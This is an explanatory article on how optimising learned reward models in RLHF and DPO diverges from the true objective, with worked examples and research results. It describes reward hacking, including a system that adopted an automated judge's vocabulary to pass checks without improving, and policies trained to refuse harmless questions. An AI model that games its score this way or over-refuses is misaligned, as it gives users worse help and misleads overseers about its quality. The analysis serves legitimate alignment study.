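# How optimising a learned reward model diverges from the true objective, and the welfare lost as a result

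## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as a welfare loss?

A reward model is a model that scores each output of an AI system to estimate how good people would judge it to be. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots, rely on reward models because the qualities people want in an answer are hard to put into a formula, and asking a person about every answer produced in training would be too expensive. The true objective is what those people actually value, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Training pushes the system to raise its score, which is a measurable proxy for that objective. People get better answers when the score tracks what they value, but when it doesn't, the system can drift towards outputs that score well and leave the people who rely on it worse off.

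### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The second stage uses comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

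A single preference label carries little information. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of preference judgements, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The label used to train a reward model records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model has to infer the reason from many thousands of such pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic task checkers as further sources of labels, and the choice among them limits which distinctions a reward model can learn.

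To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

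Training works in the other direction, fitting scores to the annotators' choices. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair in the dataset, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice, and takes minus its logarithm as the penalty. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, which is logistic regression on score differences.

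The formula also represents all annotators with a single set of preferences. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores. A reward model can therefore misrepresent the preferences of the people a system serves even when it fits its training data well.

### How the score steers the system

A policy is the system's rule for choosing outputs, expressed as probabilities. Call the policy before optimisation the reference policy, π₀, and the policy after optimisation π. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers with high scores. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They usually maximise

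average score under π − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the second term is a charge for moving away from the reference policy and τ sets how steep the charge is.

KL divergence, the quantity in that term, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each output, take its probability under π, divide by its probability under π₀, and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms, over the outputs that π produces, is the KL divergence:

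KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that starts out choosing evenly between two answers and ends up choosing one of them 90% of the time has moved 0.37 nats.

The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 1, scoring one point higher than another output raises an output's relative probability by a factor of 2.7. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Lowering τ is therefore one way to increase optimisation pressure, which is how hard the policy is pushed towards a high proxy score.

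Best-of-n applies the same score without any further training of the language model. The system draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This too produces a new policy, since high-scoring outputs now reach the user more often than before, and there is a well-known formula for how far it has moved:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by giving every possible output a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to its score among the reference policy's outputs. A single random draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1 everywhere. The chance that all n draws fall below u is uⁿ, so the returned output has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at u. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of these densities over returned outputs gives log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Because the distance grows with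 the logarithm of n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached only about 10 nats when they took one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although researchers had long treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The bound is close when each output is so rare that n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is usually true of long passages of text but often not of one-word answers.

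A given number of nats also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two.

### Goodhart's law and the location of the error

Worry about proxies is older than machine learning. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the law began as a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the early 1970s, he writes, the statistical relationships that predicted demand for money had broken down in most developed countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank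 had chosen as its preferred indicator.

The adage is too blunt a guide to reward models, because many errors in a score do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If the constant is 100, every score is wrong by 100 points, but optimising the proxy gives the same result. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so no set of comparisons could reveal it. Best-of-n returns the same output because the ranking is the same. In reinforcement learning, the constant adds 100 to the average score of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, because the system only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

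An error that looks negligible can still mislead optimisation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy system with one good output, whose true value is 0, and a set of bad outputs, each with a true value of −1. The automated judge scores the good output correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is +1 and the reference policy produces a bad output once in a thousand times, the judge is off by 2 points on the bad outputs, but its average error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.002. A reviewer who checks 500 of those outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones. Yet the judge ranks every bad output above the good one, so under enough optimisation pressure the policy concentrates on the bad outputs.

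This is local miscalibration, meaning error that is concentrated in one region of outputs and can have little effect on the reward model's average accuracy. Comparing it with the constant of 100 shows why average error is a poor guide to danger. The danger depends on whether the error causes the reward model to score some outputs above better ones, and whether optimisation favours those overrated outputs.

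*Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on post-training language models, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its theoretical analysis attributes overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains in proxy score lower the true objective, mainly to reward model errors in the high-reward region. A reward model that ranks excellent answers correctly can be quite wrong about mediocre ones and still guide training well. The high-reward region has to include all the outputs the reward model places at the top, even if they are bad, because in the toy system all the damage comes from bad outputs with high scores.

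### Shortfall and net harm

The welfare lost through an error depends on what we compare the result with. For example, suppose a user has a tax question and the system can give three answers.

| Answer | Welfare to the user | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but vague | 6 | 8 |
| Correct and complete | 9 | 7 |

The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so the user's average welfare is 5. The average score is also 5, so the reward model is right on average across the reference policy's outputs. Its only errors are overrating the vague answer by 2 points and underrating the complete one by 2. Strong optimisation makes the system give the vague answer every time, and the user's welfare is then 6.

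Optimisation leaves the user 1 point better off than before, but 3 points worse off than the same effort would have with an accurate score, which would have produced the complete answer and a welfare of 9. Those 3 points are the shortfall, the difference between the best achievable welfare and welfare under the optimised policy. Net harm occurs only when welfare falls below that of the reference policy, which does not happen here. It would happen if the wrong answer scored 10 and the other scores stayed the same. The system would then give the wrong answer every time, the shortfall would be 9, and the user would be 5 points worse off than with the unoptimised system.

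Net harm always implies a shortfall, because the developer could have done better by keeping the reference policy. A shortfall without net harm is easy to overlook, because the new policy still improves on the reference policy.

Researchers use both measures. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the policy they obtain falls short of the one they would have obtained by optimising the true reward directly, with the KL penalty counted for both. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the term reward hacking, a common name for the exploitation of a faulty score, only when optimisation leaves true reward below what the starting policy achieved. They reason that the designer may then be better off using the starting policy. In one of their cases, this baseline is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*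 (2025) adopts the same threshold and proves that policies optimised for its repaired rewards do not fall below it. Staying above the threshold is useful, but a system can do so and still fail to deliver most of the possible benefit.

Net harm is also easier to observe than the shortfall. A developer can estimate net harm by asking people to compare the new system with the old one. Estimating the shortfall requires knowing how good the best achievable policy would have been, and nobody has that policy outside an artificial experiment.

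### Divergence as a difference between two objectives

Economists have their own vocabulary for this situation. A principal is the person or organisation whose goals are to be served, and an agent, or delegate, is whoever or whatever acts for them. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, applies it to AI systems that choose on a person's behalf, such as a purchasing assistant that maximises a learned and locally miscalibrated proxy. Perrier defines the divergence D as the delegate's objective U minus the principal's welfare W:

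D = U − W.

The definition assigns a number to each possible choice. In the tax example, U is the reward model's score, and D is 0 for the wrong answer, +2 for the vague one and −2 for the complete one.

From this Perrier derives a limit on the principal's loss. The delegate picks the option with the highest U, so U is at least as high for its choice as for the option that would have been best for the principal. Replace U with W + D on both sides and rearrange, and the result is

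welfare lost ≤ D(delegate's choice) − D(principal's best option).

In the example, the loss is 3 and the limit is 2 − (−2) = 4. The limit depends only on the difference in divergence between two options, so adding 100 to every score raises D by 100 everywhere but leaves the limit at 4. Perrier also states a looser limit, twice the largest absolute value of D. Adding the same constant raises this limit from 4 to 204, although the user's loss is still 3.

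Changing the units causes more trouble than adding a constant. If every score is multiplied by ten, the system still ranks the three answers in the same order and still chooses the vague one. But D is now 74 for the vague answer and 61 for the complete one, and neither figure describes anything that happened to the user. Perrier therefore requires U and W to be on a common scale before their difference is read as a welfare gap. Rescaling is harmless only if it applies to both. Wahi similarly notes that the average gap between proxy and true reward depends on the proxy's units and offset. Wahi also distinguishes a growing gap from a fall in true reward, since both rewards can rise while the gap widens.

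A reward model's scores reflect how predictably people choose between answers, not how much the choice matters to their welfare. In the Bradley–Terry model, each point of difference between two answers multiplies the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one by a fixed factor. If 99% of annotators prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one, the scores differ by 4.6 points. If only 60% prefer a safe answer to one that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, because many don't notice the error, the scores differ by 0.4 points. The spelling mistake therefore lowers the score by more than ten times as much as the dangerous dose, even though the dose could do far more harm.

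## How does a small local error become a large loss?

In the tax example, the reference policy already gave the overrated answer a third of the time. When overrated outputs are rare at first, optimisation can make them common, and the loss can then be hundreds of times the reward model's average error.

### How the optimised policy reweights outputs

A short argument shows why the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/τ). (Many papers write λ or β instead of τ.) At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another can't raise the penalised objective, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. For an output y with score s(y), it is worth

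s(y) − τ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − τ.

The first term is the gain in score, and the other two are the increase in the KL charge. Setting the whole expression equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/τ) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, an economic analysis of where to build preferences into an AI system, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

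In this formula, an output's rarity affects its probability only through the factor π₀(y), while its score is in an exponent that grows without limit as τ falls. When τ is small, a rare output therefore needs only a modest advantage in score to become common.

Suppose a system produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs have probability 0.900, a true value of 0 and a reward model score of 0. Good outputs have probability 0.099, a true value of 1 and a score of 1. Flawed outputs have probability 0.001, a true value of −2 and a score of 3. The reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 outputs correctly and overrates the other by 5 points, so its average error is 0.005.

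| τ | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Expected score | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 69.9% | 26.8% | 3.3% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.92 | −1.89 | 6.55 |

Mild optimisation helps because good outputs start out 99 times as common as flawed ones and also become more likely. But optimisation multiplies the odds of a flawed output relative to a good one by exp(2/τ), which is 12 at τ = 0.8, 55 at τ = 0.5 and nearly 3,000 at τ = 0.25. True value peaks near τ = 0.8, and optimisation does net harm below about τ = 0.56, where roughly one output in eight is flawed. By τ = 0.25, the average error over the system's own outputs has risen from 0.005 to 4.8, although each output's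 score is unchanged. With an accurate score, the expected true value at the same τ would be 0.86.

Making the flawed outputs rarer initially offers little protection. If their starting probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, and ordinary outputs were correspondingly more likely, flawed outputs would still make up 72% of outputs at τ = 0.25.

Differentiating the formula shows that, as 1/τ increases, expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the current policy. The two have a correlation of 0.87 under the reference policy, so optimisation at first raises expected true value. As flawed outputs become common, the covariance shrinks, reaches zero at the turning point near τ = 0.8, and then becomes negative.

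As a faulty score is optimised, true value may rise before it falls, or it may fall from the start. Wahi calculates an example of each, using five possible outputs and two faulty scores. The first score overrates two rare outputs, and optimising it raises true value from 0.31 to about 0.67 before strong optimisation brings it down to 0.40. The second score gives its largest overestimate to a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, so true value falls immediately.

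Wahi also gives an upper limit on the change in average error, which is M × √(KL/2) when the reward model's errors span M points. In the three-output example M is 5, so a move of 1.2 nats allows a change of up to 3.9 points, while the actual change at τ = 0.5 is about 1. The limit is loose, but it depends on the range of the errors and not on how often they occur under the reference policy.

Best-of-n can also select flawed outputs. The system selects a flawed output whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Expected true value peaks at 0.87 at about n = 34, when the system nearly always draws a good output and seldom a flawed one, and falls to −0.90 at n = 1,000. Because best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, the size of the overestimate makes no difference as long as flawed outputs rank first. Under the KL penalty, however, reducing the score of flawed outputs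 from 3 to 1.5 would cut their share of outputs at τ = 0.5 from 19.8% to 1.2%.

Gao and colleagues give a real example, in which a large, fixed "gold" reward model stands in for the true objective. They asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to pick the best answer. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the small model scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. For the best of 100, a reply about a tornado, the small model's score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

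### How long training takes to reach a rare error

The reweighting formula gives the optimal policy for the penalised problem, but training may stop long before reaching it. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, change an output's weight at a rate that depends on its current probability multiplied by its advantage (how far its score exceeds the policy's average).

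At the start of the three-output example, that product is 0.099 × 0.898 = 0.089 for good outputs and 0.001 × 2.898 = 0.003 for flawed ones. This assumes each kind of output has its own adjustable weight and ignores the KL penalty. Good outputs therefore gain weight about 30 times as fast as flawed ones, even though flawed outputs score three times as high.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If the reward model is wrong only about a set of outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on its scores for a fixed time gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. However, the starting probability that their guarantee allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

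Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple linear policy. In a real language model, outputs share features, so training that favours one output can raise the probability of similar ones. A flawed answer that closely resembles good ones could therefore become common sooner than its rarity suggests. The three-output table is best read as showing the direction in which a score pushes the policy, and the speed depends on the training method.

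### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, and some can do more harm than others.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Annotators sometimes choose the wrong answer by accident, and a reward model trained on their choices picks up some of these accidents. Outputs at the top of its ranking are then partly good and partly lucky. Let X be an output's true value, Z independent noise and S = X + Z the score, and define

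k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The covariance of X − kS with S is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. If X and Z are normally distributed, zero covariance implies independence, so knowing the score reveals nothing about X − kS. Its expected value therefore stays at E[X] − kE[S] whatever the score is, and adding kS back gives

E[X | S] = E[X] + k(S − E[S]).

The factor k is the regressional shrinkage. If true value and noise have equal variance, k is 0.5, and an output that scores 3 points above average has an expected true value only 1.5 points above average. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same result holds for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits.

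This mechanism causes a shortfall because some of the selection is for luck, but it can't make true value fall. k is positive whenever outputs differ in true value, so an output with a higher score always has a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall as the proxy score rose, and concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another mechanism was involved. Occasional enormous noise would violate them, because the highest scores could then be almost entirely noise. The three-output example also falls outside the model, since expected true value goes from 0 to 1 to −2 as the score rises.

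Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the relationship behind the score no longer holds. Suppose the training data contained only short and medium answers, and the longer ones were always better. The reward model may learn that extra length always improves an answer, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the annotators compared. Gao and colleagues have seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. They expect extremal failure to account for most of the decline in their gold scores.

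Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why a small local error can become a large loss. The learned relationship may be too simple, leaving out terms that hardly matter for ordinary outputs but dominate for extreme ones. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. More varied training data can correct an oversimplified relationship, but it won't reveal a change in the relationship if it all comes from below the point where the change occurs.

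Even within the familiar range, length can also mislead because it predicts quality in the data without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Wahi reports a production case in which an automated judge assessed a system's explanations of its findings. A revised prompt led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

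A harmlessness reward model in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) may have failed in the same way. Trained policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave these refusals high scores. A second reward model that was not used in training penalised them. The problem did not appear on a set of prompts that were all harmful. This is probably because refusing is the right response to a dangerous request, so refusals correlate with harmlessness in preference data, even though refusing a harmless question makes nobody safer. One could also call this an extremal failure, since the policy extended refusal to prompts where it no longer helps.

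Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. The equivalent for a reward model would be a policy that deliberately exploits how the scoring works to serve some other goal. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models, from the GPT-3 family, were not capable enough for this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that are. The other mechanisms don't require intent, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

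### When the reward contains a spurious feature

Gans studies a reward that mixes what people want with something irrelevant. Let q be the probability that an answer is acceptable, and let s now stand for a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, such as a confident tone. The reward is

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned with acceptability. Substituting r into the reweighting formula shows what happens to answers at each level of acceptability. Their total probability is multiplied by exp(αq/τ) and by a second factor,

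m(q) = average of exp((1 − α)s/τ) over the reference policy's answers with acceptability q,

before renormalisation.

The result depends on how m(q) varies. If the spurious feature is unrelated to acceptability, m(q) is the same at every level and cancels out. The policy then improves as it would under an accurate reward, but more slowly, as if τ were τ/α. This matches the regressional case, where independent noise weakens optimisation without reversing it. If some unacceptable answers have very high values of s, however, m(q) gives them more weight, and a lower τ strengthens the effect. Gans calls this Goodhart amplification.

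A small example has α = 0.6 and three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward appears reliable before optimisation. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 over the reference policy's answers, because answer A scores higher than answer B on both reward and acceptability, and answer C is rare. The reference policy's average acceptability is 0.743. As τ approaches zero, the optimised policy comes to give answer C every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

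C's reward is just 0.02 higher than A's, so it takes strong optimisation pressure to cause a loss in this example. As τ falls, the average acceptability given by the reweighting formula first rises to about 0.86, near τ = 0.035, and drops below its starting level only when τ is less than about 0.008. Any output that wrongly ranks first will eventually cause a loss as the pressure increases, but a narrow lead delays it.

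Gans adds that the spurious feature may relate to acceptability differently in use than it did in the preference data. For example, a confident tone might be a fair sign of accuracy in the answers that annotators compared, but a poor one in the answers to users' later questions.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of answers that people have ranked but that were not used in training. In the three-output example, the reward model correctly ranks 98.9% of the pairs drawn from the reference policy whose true values differ. A test of 500 such pairs would show five or six mistakes, which a developer could easily attribute to annotator error.

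The same reward model is much less accurate on outputs from the policy it was used to optimise. On pairs of these outputs, its accuracy is 85% at τ = 0.8, 50% at τ = 0.5 and 0.5% at τ = 0.25. Nobody can measure this accuracy before optimisation, because the pairs come from the optimised policy.

Experiments confirm that the source of the test pairs matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparison pairs from a standard dataset and from the language model they were about to train. The reward model trained only on standard pairs had the highest accuracy on standard data, at 76%, and the lowest on the language model's own outputs, at 59%. The one trained only on the language model's outputs scored 63% on standard data and 66% on those outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models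 with high accuracy on standard data but low accuracy on the language model's own outputs were poor guides for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the outputs very similar scores, and the language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so it rises tenfold when the variance falls a thousandfold. Low variance slows training but doesn't push the policy towards bad outputs. It helps to explain why, in their experiment, accuracy on standard data had a correlation of −0.51 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The comparison included the reward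 model built to give similar scores, and they note that the relationship varies with the set of reward models compared.

A broader test by Shang and colleagues gave a less extreme but still discouraging result. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. They checked how well ordinary ranking accuracy and several refinements of it predicted the gain in true reward. One refinement, which ignores a wrong ranking when the inferior output scores too low for training to favour it, usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently improve the predictions, which suggests that mistakes about rare benchmark answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these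 runs.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Two versions of a reward model, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, performed about equally well on a benchmark of human preferences, but their results differed more when they were used in reinforcement learning.

Held-out tests can still be informative when the reward models and the test data are closely matched. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were about equally robust to best-of-n selection, regardless of their size and training data. All their reward models learned from the same gold model, and the comparisons were between the language model's own outputs.

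## How large is the divergence when it is measured?

To measure the divergence, researchers need to know how good a system's outputs really are at every stage of optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, and the differences between stages can be so small that researchers need a very large number of judgements to detect a trend. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using their gold reward model in place of people, both to label the training data for smaller reward models and to check whether optimising against those models improved the outputs.

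### The rise and fall of the gold score

The experiment copied the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing. The labels contained no noise, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and training data.

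The team then raised the proxy score with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, leaving out the KL penalty in the main runs. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and they set the reference policy's average gold score to 0:

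best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The fitted constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal failure, and infer regressional shrinkage from the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score.

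Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × exp(α/β − 1).

Overoptimisation starts at the peak and erodes the gain from there, but net harm starts only once the gold score has fallen back to 0. This happens at twice the peak's d (four times its KL divergence) for best-of-n, and at 2.7 times the peak's d (7.4 times its KL divergence) for reinforcement learning. Suppose a best-of-n system does best at n = 20, a KL divergence of 2.0 nats. According to the formula, it would still beat the reference policy until about 8.2 nats, or n = 9,700.

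The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. To test whether it could predict new data as well as fit old data, they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the curve. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. That formula extrapolated well from the early part of each run to the later part, but the team had no comparable set of unseen results for it. It also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where it implies that the gold score rises infinitely steeply.

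### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. β appears in an exponential in the formula for the peak, so small changes in β can change the peak substantially. For example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

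More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that guesses at random has an average penalty of 0.693 on test comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

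The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, thinking the larger one might exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes from the GPT-3 family provide little evidence about the behaviour of much more capable policies.

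When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping training earlier would have done. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

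The gold curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning peaks somewhat higher.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what fresh labels would be worth. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If every round follows the same curve, the gains add up to

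k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The final term is the benefit of relabelling. The team did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the rounds then become too short for the formula to apply.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the reweighting formula for the score of an output, which gives τ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when this score is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, so training can fit the annotators' choices by adjusting only the policy's probabilities. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, which can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

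*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using three model sizes and seven strengths of the KL constraint. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the constraint was weak, the best result often came after a quarter of the training data, and training on the rest made the summaries worse.

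The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a hump of roughly this shape but do not show which formula is right.

The model with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimise almost at once, whereas the one with 6.9 billion showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward model's accuracy on comparisons had no visible relation to the win rate. Correcting for length, the most familiar bias in preference data, did not remove the hump.

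### What ten times as much data buys

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the true values of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved K nats can be about as selective as best-of-N sampling with N = e^K. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the policy can gain at most about σ√(2K). The formal proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

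The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs. The data contain no information about any other output, so choosing an output outside this set brings no gain on average. Even a perfect reading of the data could only find the best of the 2M outputs, which is worth about σ√(2 log 2M). (The exact limit also accounts for only some outputs suiting a given prompt.) Developers can get fairly close to this limit by using the M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) outputs, which ranks those outputs completely. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of only about √2.

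The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't explain why true value falls after the peak. In the construction that approaches the bound, the proxy equals the expected true value given the data, so optimising it can't lower expected true value. The theorem also assumes that outputs are independent, which is a strong assumption because a real reward model learns something about an answer from comparisons of similar answers.

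Aouad and colleagues tested the formula experimentally. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score reached as n increased. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

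A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, because log M and its square root have similar shapes over this range. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiment is stronger evidence that gains grow very slowly with data than that they follow the square root of log M.

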